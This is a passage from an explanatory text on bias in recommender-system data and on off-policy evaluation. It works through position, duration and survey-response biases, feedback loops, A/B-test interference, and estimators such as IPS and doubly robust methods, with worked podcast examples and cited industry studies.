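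One remedy weights each rating by one over the probability that it would appear in the data, so a rare one-star rating also represents the many that people never gave. Researchers tried this on more than 300,000 Yahoo ratings of songs that people had chosen themselves, then tested the predictions on randomly chosen songs. The weighting reduced the root mean square error from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. In a smaller experiment, in which 290 people shopped for coats, the error fell only from 1.10 to 1.05. The improvement on Yahoo also required some random data, because the researchers used 5% of the random-song ratings to estimate the probabilities.

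Without random data, these probabilities are noisy, and a few enormous weights can dominate the result. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, therefore compared recommenders within groups of items that had similar exposure, much as we compared genres within times of day. They found that a tiny minority of heavily promoted items had distorted which recommender seemed best. Their method's rankings agreed with those from random exposure 14% better on the Yahoo data and 40% better on the coat data.

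### Position on the page

People click more on items near the top of a list. The simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximate measured click rates by making the attention that the $n$th item gets proportional to $n^{-0.8}$. The tenth item then gets about 16% as much attention as the first. If 10% of users click a drama in first place and 2% click a quiz in tenth place, dividing each rate by the item's attention relative to first place gives 10% for the drama and about 13% for the quiz. The quiz is probably more appealing, although the log shows five times as many clicks on the drama.

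The effect of an item's position on the attention it gets is hard to estimate from ordinary logs. Rankers put better items at the top, so those items may get more feedback because of their position, their quality, or both. Randomly swapping the positions of some items separates the two effects.

Correcting for position also doesn't account for items that never appeared on the page. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) correct for both position and these missing items, using a method that economists developed for data in which some outcomes are missing for reasons other than chance. Their corrections were more accurate than existing ones, especially when position had a moderate effect or none.

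When there are few clicks, the weights can make a corrected ranking worse than the one it replaces. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, addresses this by training on the lower end of a confidence interval for performance. With high probability, the new ranking is then at least as good as the current one. This guarantee fails if people don't click in the way the correction assumes, so Gupta also developed a method that remains safe when they don't. Matching the current ranking is a modest standard, but the guarantee is useful to a service that would otherwise have to test the new ranking on its users.

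### Long videos and watch time

Long videos collect more watch time partly because there is more to watch. A recommender that maximises watch time therefore shows more of them, and they make up more of its next round of training data. Zhan, Pei and colleagues found that Kuaishou's recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months (*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, 2022). The researchers kept the absolute numbers confidential, so the size of the shift isn't public.

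They wanted to keep the natural effect of length on viewing but remove its effect on which videos the app shows. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the training data into 30 equal groups by video length.
2. Replace each watch time with its percentile within the group. Watching 18 seconds of a 20-second clip might be at the 90th percentile for short clips, while watching 60 seconds of a ten-minute video might be at the 20th percentile for long ones.
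3. Train one model to predict these percentiles.
4. Convert each predicted percentile back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

Kuaishou tested the method for 24 hours on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Watch time was 0.746% higher than with a model that directly predicted watch time in seconds. The company's algorithm improvements average about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly.

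However, the last step of this correction turns the two percentiles back into 18 and 60 seconds, so a system that ranks by predicted seconds still prefers the long video that Maya soon abandoned. The method predicts watch time more accurately, but watch time is still the reward.

The model ranked videos better offline mainly because it predicted percentiles instead of seconds, not because it split videos into groups by length. The model that predicted seconds put 68.4% of pairs of views in the right order. Predicting percentiles without groups raised this to 70.8%, and adding the groups raised it to about 71.5%. Researchers have proposed further corrections every year since, including *DADF* (2026).

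### Who answers the survey

Suppose 60% of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 3% of the satisfied viewers but only 1% of the others answer a survey about it. About 82% of the answers will then be positive. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this pattern at Google, with higher response rates where ratings were higher.

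To measure nonresponse bias directly, a company would need to know how satisfied non-respondents were. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimates this for customer service by using a model to predict satisfaction from the transcript of every session. Predicted satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the 537 sessions with a survey response and 2.91 in the 8,343 without one. A video app usually has no transcripts, so it has to rely on weaker evidence about users who don't respond.

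The Google team trained a network to predict both satisfaction and the chance of a response, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that chance. In the invented example, each satisfied answer would count about 33 times and each dissatisfied one 100 times, which restores the true 60%. The team also capped the weights, which added some bias but kept a few answers from dominating. In a live test, unsatisfying viewing fell overall. It fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

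*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar correction used at TikTok. It relies on predicting whether a user will answer a survey, and one of the best predictors is how many surveys the user has answered before. For the quarter of cases least likely to get a response, the corrected model gave a disliked video a higher predicted risk of dislike than another video 86% of the time, up from 71%. In an A/B test, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

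Like Meta's survey weights, these corrections miss anything the service doesn't record, such as Maya's mood. Getting more people to answer surveys would help more, but that is difficult too. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that very few readers of a research news service took part in its weekly surveys, and that the team behind it is considering whether it needs to offer incentives.

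### Moods and intentions

If the drama and quiz app didn't record the time of day, its log would show only that people finished 52% of dramas and 28% of quizzes. This could mean that people are more likely to finish what they watch in the evening, whatever the genre, or that they prefer dramas at any hour. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations produce the same log.

A user's mood and intentions can have the same effect as the missing clock. Someone who opens the app to relax for an hour may choose more dramas and also finish more of whatever she watches. We can't tell from the log how large the resulting error is. We know it is 24 percentage points in the invented example only because we made up the true answer.

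*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) tries to infer hidden confounders from which films each person has watched. In its example, an ordinary recommender treats a viewer as mainly a fan of westerns and gives little weight to the Korean dramas she also watched. The corrected recommender suggests more of both. This approach may detect lasting influences that affect many of a person's choices, but a brief influence, such as a bad day, leaves hardly any trace in years of viewing.

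### When a system trains on its own choices

A biased log does more harm when a service uses it to train the system that produces the next log. Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one based on her tastes and the item's rank. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

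The researchers matched each user with the person most similar to her according to the recommender and measured how much their choices overlapped. If two people have each watched ten videos and have four in common, the overlap is 4 out of 16 different videos, or 25%. The researchers compared the measured overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that had complete information about everyone's tastes.

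After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With constant retraining, it rose and stayed above the ideal level for every kind of recommender except one that chose at random, and users got no matching benefit. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to have become most like their neighbours. Since tastes were fixed, people's behaviour converged only because of what they saw.

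The simulated users were unusual in that, on average, they already knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so a recommender could help them discover little. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data increased users' benefit and reduced the convergence.

Evidence from real users is less discouraging. In an A/B test on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalisation reduced the average daily popularity of recommended articles by over 49%. This is compatible with the simulations, in which showing everyone the most popular items made people's behaviour more alike than any personalised method did. Personalisation may narrow what people see compared with an ideal system but broaden it compared with one list for everyone. However, the test measured short-term effects, and a feedback loop may take many rounds of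 training to develop.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for the feedback loop in a large experiment at Google. Some countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content, while others kept the existing one, and both algorithms learned from shared data. Among the countries that kept the existing algorithm, engagement with the promoted content was higher where past viewing habits were more similar to those in the countries with the new one. This suggests that clicks in one country changed recommendations in another. But countries with similar viewing habits may also share a language, so some of the content could have spread in other ways.

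### What random choices cost

Choosing recommendations at random prevents confounding instead of correcting for it afterwards. If the drama and quiz app chose the genre of each recommendation by coin toss, it would show about 50 of each genre in the morning and 50 in the evening. People would finish about 10 of each in the morning and 30 in the evening, so both genres would have a completion rate of about 40%. The comparison would be fair even if nobody had recorded the time of day or the users' moods.

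Random exposure gives people worse recommendations. Jadidinejad and colleagues consider fully random exposure impractical for this reason, though they don't measure the loss. Suppose people finish 60% of well-chosen videos but only 20% of random ones. Choosing one video in a hundred at random would lower the overall rate from 60% to 59.6%, a relative loss of 0.7%. Large services announce gains of about that size as successes. Random exposure also provides little information about each video, since a million random recommendations spread over a million videos give each one a single viewing.

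Services can randomise more gently, for instance by drawing only some of their picks at random, as YouTube has tried. Another option is to randomise a small change to the scores. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform that randomly selected some of its users and added a small bonus to the scores of videos reminding them to go to sleep. The bonus applied only late at night, starting at 1 a.m., and only until the user had seen a reminder:

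$$\text{Score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b.$$

The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear in a person's feed but did not guarantee that it would. Because a small bonus changes the feed only when a reminder was already close to being included, the experiment provides little evidence about people whose feeds would never otherwise have included one.

Even when a platform assigns a new feed at random, users choose whether to answer a survey about it. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that nonresponse bias remains in A/B tests. If a new feed annoys some users so much that they ignore the survey, the average rating could go up.

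### When users and creators affect one another

Writing a user's potential outcome as $Y(a)$ assumes that her response depends only on what the service shows her. Statisticians use the term interference for cases where the recommendations shown to other people also affect her response. Randomly assigning users to two groups doesn't remove interference, because the groups still influence each other.

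Shared training data can make an A/B test understate the effect of a change. Suppose that promoting new videos to everyone would raise the time people spend on them by 10%. In the test, the old algorithm also uses data from the group that sees the promotions to learn which new videos are good, so its own users spend 3% more time on them. The test then shows a difference of only about 7%.

Brennan and colleagues call this symbiosis bias and compare three ways to reduce it:

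- Each algorithm can train only on data from its own users. But both then have less data, and the algorithm with the smaller group may suffer more.
- The service can assign whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. This works well only if it can tell which users influence one another's recommendations.
- It can split the catalogue as well as the users, so that the groups never watch the same videos. But each group then has fewer videos to choose from.

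In simulations, each design reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes completely separating the two groups as often infeasible.

Content creators are another source of interference, because they keep working for the old ranking during a small test. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that a new thumbnail format on the games platform Roblox had no significant effect in A/B tests but a positive effect after launch. Zheng and Zhao think creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. They also report that changes to the ranking had larger benefits after launch than in tests. They give no effect sizes. They also don't explain how they measured the effects after launch, so other changes on the platform could account for some of the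 difference.

One recommendation is to expand a test in stages, including one in which half of the users get the new version. If the measured effect grows as more people get the new version, creators or the algorithm are probably adapting. Adaptation can also make things worse, as when people on X began begging for replies in their posts. In that case, the new ranking would look better in a small test than it turns out to be.

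## Estimating a new policy's value from old logs

Even a small A/B test tries a new policy on real users, and engineers have many more ideas than they can test this way. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Spotify running 200 offline tests a week but only 5 A/B tests. Off-policy evaluation is the offline alternative. It uses data collected under an existing policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how well a new one, called the target policy, would do.

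Suppose an app recommends one of two podcasts, A or B, and chooses between them at random. The target policy would use different probabilities.

| | Logging policy | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast A | 80% | 800 | 80 | 10% | 20% |
| Podcast B | 20% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 80% |

The logged click rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 0.14. The target policy would show the more popular podcast much more often, so it should have a higher click rate. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all users are alike.

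### Predicting the missing clicks

The direct method trains a model $\hat r(s,a)$ to predict the reward for showing $a$ in state $s$. It then averages the predictions over what the target policy $\pi$ would show:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a).$$

If the model predicts the click rates in the table, the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 0.26. The calculation doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities, so the method works even if nobody recorded them. The estimate's variance is usually low because the model pools information from many records.

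The estimate is prone to bias because it depends mostly on items that the target policy favours, while the model learns mostly from items that the logging policy favoured. If the model predicts 20% for podcast B instead of 30%, the estimate drops to 0.18. More data won't fix this if the model is too simple to capture what makes B different.

### Weighting the clicks that happened

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no reward model. It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's:

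$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i.$$

The weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for podcast A and 0.8/0.2, or 4, for podcast B. The estimate is therefore $(80 \times 0.25 + 60 \times 4)/1000$, which is again 0.26.

An action appears in the log with probability $\pi_0$, so weighting it by $\pi/\pi_0$ cancels $\pi_0$ and makes the action count as if it appeared with probability $\pi$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many logs, if the service knows the propensity $\pi_0$ of every recommendation in the log and if the logging policy sometimes shows everything that the target policy might show. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, call the second condition common support.

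Weighting the clicks increases the variance of the estimate, because each click on B counts four times, including the lucky ones. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.030, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.32. An A/B test that made 1,000 recommendations with the target policy would have a standard error of 0.014. The log would have to be 4.7 times as long to match that.

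The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. If the logging policy chooses uniformly among $K$ options and the target policy is deterministic, the two agree on about $1/K$ of the records, and the rest get a weight of zero. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that chooses among five push notifications. They warn that a carelessly calculated confidence interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is.

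### Normalising and capping the weights

Suppose that by chance the logging policy had shown B only 180 times and A 820 times, with the same click rates. IPS would give 0.237 instead of 0.26, even though nothing about the podcasts or the users had changed. The weights should average 1, but in this log they average 0.925. Self-normalised IPS corrects for this by dividing by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

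This gives 0.256. The method needs the same propensities as ordinary IPS and has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. It usually has lower variance, though *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports simulations in which the method made no difference or slightly increased the error.

A similar correction subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, in large logs, self-normalising is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to the target policy's true value. That value rarely minimises the variance, but a formula gives the $\beta$ that does. In the podcast example, the best $\beta$ is 0.313 instead of 0.26, but it lowers the variance by only 1%. The benefit can be much larger when the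 policies differ more.

Capping replaces any weight above a limit $\lambda$ with $\lambda$. Gruson and colleagues give the example of a playlist that the logging policy shows with probability 0.001 and the target policy with probability 0.5. Without a cap, one stream of that playlist counts 500 times, so a few such streams can dominate the estimate.

Capping the weights lowers the variance but adds a bias that remains however long the log is. With a cap of 2, the podcast estimate is $(80 \times 0.25 + 60 \times 2)/1000$, or 0.14. This equals the logging policy's click rate, so the estimate shows none of the new policy's improvement. Capping and then normalising gives 0.233, which is the correct value for a different policy that shows B two thirds of the time.

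### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's prediction and uses weighted records to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

The model that predicts a 20% click rate for podcast B gives a direct estimate of 0.18. At that rate, the 200 times the app showed B would have produced 40 clicks, but the log has 60. Each of the 20 extra clicks has a weight of 4, so together they add 80/1000 and bring the estimate to 0.26.

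The method also works if the model is right and the propensities are wrong. Suppose the engineers believe the logging policy showed B 25% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. IPS then gives 0.213, but a doubly robust estimate with the correct click rates stays at 0.26, because the model has no prediction errors for the wrong weights to multiply. If the model and the propensities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.244.

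The table compares the methods on the original log of 1,000 recommendations. The true value is 0.26. The reward model is the one that underrates B, and its predictions stay fixed.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.18 | 0 |
| IPS | 0.26 | 0.030 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| IPS capped at 2 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| IPS capped at 2 and normalised | 0.23 | 0.022 |
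| Doubly robust | 0.26 | 0.026 |

The capped estimate has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.11 to 0.17, that excludes the true value. But with fewer than about 47 recommendations in the log, it would typically be closer to the true value than plain IPS, which would have very large random errors.

A better reward model helps less than one might hope. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the variance of the doubly robust estimator into three parts:

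$$n\,\text{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}}) = E\left[w^2\sigma^2\right] + E_s\left[\text{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}(w\,\Delta)\right] + \text{Var}_s\left(E_{a \sim \pi}[q(s,a)]\right).$$

Here $q$ is the true expected reward, $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in the reward when the same item is shown in the same state, and $\Delta$ is the model's prediction error. The last term reflects differences between users. A perfect model removes only the middle term. In the podcast example, removing it would cut the variance of IPS by only about a quarter, because even someone who knows that 30% of users click on B can't predict which ones will. Gupta and colleagues also point out that an inaccurate model can make the doubly robust estimator worse than IPS.

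### What happens over a whole session

So far we have assumed, as in a contextual bandit, that recommendations don't affect how users respond to later ones. If they do, we have to evaluate whole sequences of recommendations, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps.

Suppose each session in the podcast app has five recommendations. A session that shows B every time has a weight of $4^5$, or 1,024. The logging policy produces such a session about once in 3,125, while the target policy would produce one about a third of the time. A log of 1,000 sessions has a 73% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate leaves out about a third of the target policy's sessions. If the log contains one and the user clicked twice, that session alone adds 2.05 clicks per session to the estimate, which is more than the correct total of 1.3.

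A common rule of thumb is to estimate the usable size of a log by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight. By this estimate, 1,000 logged single recommendations provide as much information as about 308 made under the target policy, and 1,000 five-step sessions provide as much as about three. At ten steps, it takes roughly 131,000 logged sessions to match one session under the target policy, so the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps.

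Stepwise importance sampling removes some of this variance without adding bias. A user's second click can't depend on the fifth recommendation, so the reward at each step needs only the weights up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\gamma^t\, w_{0:t}^{(i)}\, r_t^{(i)}, \qquad w_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

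The first reward in a session then has a weight of at most 4, the second at most 16, and only the fifth can reach 1,024.

The sequential doubly robust estimator adds estimated value functions. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, give a formula that we can rearrange as

$$\hat V_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

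with $\hat V$ set to zero at the end of a session. The first term predicts the return at the start. At each step, the bracket compares the reward and the predicted value of the next state with what the model expected, and the weights turn these surprises into a correction. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right or if $\hat Q$ is right. But the weights still multiply, so accurate value functions matter much more for long sessions than for single recommendations.

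### Large catalogues and slates

Slates cause a similar explosion within a single page. An app can choose and order five items from a catalogue of 1,000 in about 990 trillion ways, so the log will almost never contain the exact slate that the target policy would show. *Practical Counterfactual Policy Learning for Top-𝐾 Recommendations* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2022) proves an error bound for IPS that is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of logged slates. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes four times as many logged slates.

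Researchers have found several ways to shrink the weights, each of which requires an assumption about users.

One approach is to give each position its own weight and add up the estimated rewards for all positions. Jeunen and Gupta do this with the item-position model, which assumes that a user's response to an item depends on the item and its position but not on the rest of the page. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a user ignores the third football clip because she has just watched two others.

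Liu and colleagues use a weaker assumption to remove part of the product. If the response to an item doesn't depend on anything below it, dropping the weights for lower positions causes no bias. They also drop the weights for higher positions, which does add bias. This bias grows as the target policy moves away from the logging policy, so they train the target policy with a penalty for moving too far.

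The pseudo-inverse estimator, which Swaminathan and colleagues introduced in 2017, works when the service has only one reward for the whole slate, such as the length of the visit. It assumes that this reward is a sum of unknown contributions, one for each item in its position. If the logging policy fills the $K$ positions independently, the slate's weight is

$$W = 1 - K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k.$$

Five positions with a weight of 4 each then give the slate a weight of 16 instead of 1,024. The additive assumption fails when items interact, for example when two clips of the same goal are worth little more than one.

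In 2022, Saito and Joachims proposed a method for large catalogues that weights an item's features instead of the item itself. Suppose the target policy shows a particular football clip 5% of the time and the logging policy showed it 0.01% of the time, so the clip's ordinary weight is 500. If the target policy shows short football clips 10% of the time and the logging policy showed them 5% of the time, the feature-based weight is only 2. The estimate is unbiased if the recorded features capture everything about an item that affects the reward. Recording more features makes this assumption more plausible, but it also increases the weights because fewer items share the same description.

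### Estimating the difference between two policies

A service usually wants to know whether a new policy would beat the current one. In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) estimate this difference directly from a log that a third, more random policy has collected:

$$\hat V_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i) - \pi_{\text{current}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\,r_i.$$

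Suppose a logging policy shows podcasts A and B equally often. The current policy shows B 20% of the time, and a new policy would show it 30% of the time. The true click rates of the current and new policies are 14% and 16%. With 1,000 records, the separate IPS estimates have 95% intervals of more than two percentage points on each side, so they overlap heavily. The interval for the estimated difference runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 points, which excludes zero.

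The estimated difference equals one IPS estimate minus the other. The interval is narrower because both estimates use the same clicks, so most of their chance errors cancel. The method needs the usual propensities and common support for both policies, and it helps most when the policies are similar. If they have little in common, the difference can be harder to estimate than the new policy's value alone.

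Jeunen and Ustimenko also trained policies to maximise the lower end of a confidence interval, a cautious estimate, and tested two of them on a short-video platform. The policy trained on the estimated difference raised the reward it was trained on by between 0.14% and 0.32%, with no detectable effect on retention. A policy trained on an ordinary self-normalised estimate raised the reward by between 0.04% and 0.27%. The two ranges overlap and the tests had separate control groups, so the results don't establish which training method was better.

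The same idea could make A/B tests shorter. Jeunen (2026) observes in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that when both versions would show the same video, the user's response adds noise but no information about which version is better. If two policies each always pick a single video for a given request and agree on 90% of requests, giving the requests where they agree a weight of zero can cut the variance by about 90%. The method has so far been tested only in simulations. It also assumes that the same video gets the same response in both groups, which may not hold if an earlier difference between the versions has bored or annoyed some users.

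### Long-term outcomes from early behaviour

Late outcomes are especially hard to estimate with weights because they tend to be noisy. Saito and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting users' early behaviour instead of the items they saw.

Suppose the goal is to estimate how many of the podcast app's users will still be listening in three months. The target policy would get clicks from 26% of users, and the logging policy got them from 14%. Users who clicked therefore get a weight of 26/14, or 1.86, and users who didn't click get 74/86, or 0.86. Item-based weights for the same records range from 0.25 to 4. If the podcast affects later listening only through the click, the click-based weights give an unbiased estimate with less variance.

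This is the surrogacy assumption again, and it would fail if clicking on B led to a lasting habit more often than clicking on A. Saito and colleagues therefore add a model $\hat h$ of what the early behaviour $y$ doesn't explain:

$$\hat V_{\text{LOPE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w(s_i,y_i)\left(r_i - \hat h(s_i,a_i,y_i)\right) + \hat h(s_i,\pi)\right].$$

The last term is the model's average prediction under the target policy. The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly predicts the difference in late outcomes between any two items among users with the same early behaviour. The model doesn't have to predict the outcomes themselves, which is harder. In simulations with very noisy late outcomes, the method picked the better of two policies about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for doubly robust estimation.

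### When the estimates fail

Suppose the target policy would also show a third podcast, C, 10% of the time, but the logging policy never showed it. IPS leaves out every click that C would have received. The self-normalised version implicitly assumes that C would do as well as the rest of what the target policy shows, while the direct and doubly robust methods rely on the reward model's prediction for C. An average weight well below 1 in a large log can reveal the problem, but not how popular C would have been.

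Many recommenders cause this problem by always showing the highest-scoring item. That item's propensity is 1 and every other item's is 0, so no weighting of the logs can estimate the rewards other items would have received. When a service recommends in several stages, the true propensity depends on all of them. Engineers who didn't record it have to estimate it, and errors in that estimate bias the result.

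Netflix avoids this by setting aside a small share of traffic for random exploration. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe a policy that draws artwork and video previews from a known distribution and records the probability of each choice when it makes it. They regard these exact propensities as the most important reason their offline results track online ones. Their printed IPS formula omits the target policy, which would give every model the same score, so they presumably count only the records where the new model would have made the same choice as the logging policy.

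Recorded propensities also protect against hidden confounders. The app described earlier showed mostly quizzes in the morning and mostly dramas in the evening, although people were equally likely to finish either. If it recorded a propensity of 20% for each morning drama and 80% for each evening drama, IPS gives the correct completion rate of 40% for always showing dramas, even if the log omits the time of day. If the engineers instead estimate the propensity later as 50%, because half of all recommendations were dramas, IPS gives 52%.

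A correct estimate can still go out of date, because the weights account for a change of policy but not for a new audience, new podcasts or a different season. Saito and colleagues note that people may prefer different songs at different times of year, which would bias their method and the others they tested. For example, an estimate from last December's log might be wrong for June even if it was right for December.

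The estimate also measures the value of a fixed policy, but many bandits keep learning after launch. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that two rewards could look equally good in a single offline estimate even though a bandit learned faster from one of them, because that reward provided useful feedback more often. Replaying the log step by step revealed the difference.

### How well offline estimates predict A/B tests

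Several companies have compared their offline estimates with A/B tests. Companies choose which comparisons to publish, so successes are probably overrepresented.

The most recent comparison comes from Netflix, where curators group titles into rows for the home page. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much engagement the service would lose if it removed a row and the recommender filled the gap with something else. They multiply the gain from a row when it is eligible to appear by the probability that it is eligible. They use self-normalised weights, keep propensities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, and require at least 100 observations per row.

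In 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the offline estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects. This is strong agreement, but 11 tests is few, and the figure can also be high when the estimates rank changes correctly but get their size wrong. The team tried several estimators before choosing this one, and if it used the same tests to choose, the 82% is somewhat too high. Removing a row is also a simpler change than replacing the whole ranking policy.

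Kong and colleagues provide two smaller comparisons, the first of which concerned artwork. Netflix had five separate models for different image formats, and the team tried adding information about image content, merging the models, and doing both. The table shows the changes in the offline IPS estimate for three of the formats and in the main online measure across all formats.

| Change | Short panel, offline | Landscape panel, offline | Vertical box, offline | All formats, online |
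|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image content only | +1.07% | +0.42% | −0.13% | −0.03% (not significant) |
| Merged model only | +2.24% | +1.65% | −0.30% | +0.02% (not significant) |
| Both | +5.69% | +1.67% | −0.09% | +0.13% |

The offline estimates correctly favoured doing both. But an engineer who looked only at the merged model's offline gains on the first two formats might have expected it to succeed online, where it had no detectable effect. The offline and online columns measure different things, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

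In the second comparison, on video previews, a model that used images, sound and dialogue beat one that used only images, both offline (0.380% against 0.332%) and in an A/B test (0.193% against 0.187%). Kong and colleagues say the two models ranked in the same order offline and online. Both models clearly beat the old system, but they differed by only 0.006 percentage points in the A/B test, so their order there could easily be due to chance.

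*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports a strong correlation between offline estimates and A/B tests at a payments company. The company quickly learns whether a transaction went through, so its feedback is much clearer than a podcast app's.

Saito and colleagues tested their long-term method on a music streaming service with about four million users and three recommendation policies. The methods had to estimate streaming in the third week from older logs and the first week of the experiment. The new method was the most accurate for all three policies. Mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher with doubly robust estimation, 13% to 21% higher with plain IPS, and 11% to 19% higher with a method that relied entirely on surrogacy. These margins were much smaller than in many of the simulations, and three weeks is a short test for a method meant to predict outcomes months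 away.

At Spotify, Gruson and colleagues used inverse propensity scoring (IPS), capped IPS, and a capped and normalised version to compare 12 ways of choosing playlists. The reward was 1 if the user streamed at least one track from a playlist for 30 seconds or more. They found that properly weighted offline estimates correlated well with A/B results and were very likely to identify the best systems to test. The conditions were favourable, since the page drew on only about 200 playlists plus the user's recent listening, and the production system already randomised some of its choices. Early streams are also weak evidence of whether people were still listening two months later.

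*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) reports the largest set of tests. It compares offline estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests of a commercial recommender, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. Each estimate used only the control group's data to predict how much better or worse the new policy would do. Gruson and colleagues cite the paper as a successful demonstration of capped and normalised weights.

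## Training a policy from logs with policy gradients

Off-policy evaluation scores a policy that engineers have already built. A service can also use its logs to find a better policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected return. That direction is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Google used with its satisfaction reward, is the simplest way to estimate it.

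### The REINFORCE gradient

Suppose an app recommends podcast A 80% of the time and podcast B 20% of the time. People listen for 3 minutes on average after seeing A and 12 minutes after seeing B, so the expected return $J$ is 4.8 minutes. If the policy has parameters $\theta$, the gradient for a single recommendation is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a).$$

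The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. It turns the gradient into an average over recommendations drawn from the policy, which the app can estimate by making recommendations and seeing what happens. For a sequence of recommendations, the return $G_t$ takes the place of the immediate reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = E_\pi\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

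The app makes a recommendation, waits for the return, and then makes that recommendation more likely in that situation, in proportion to the return. This doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities.

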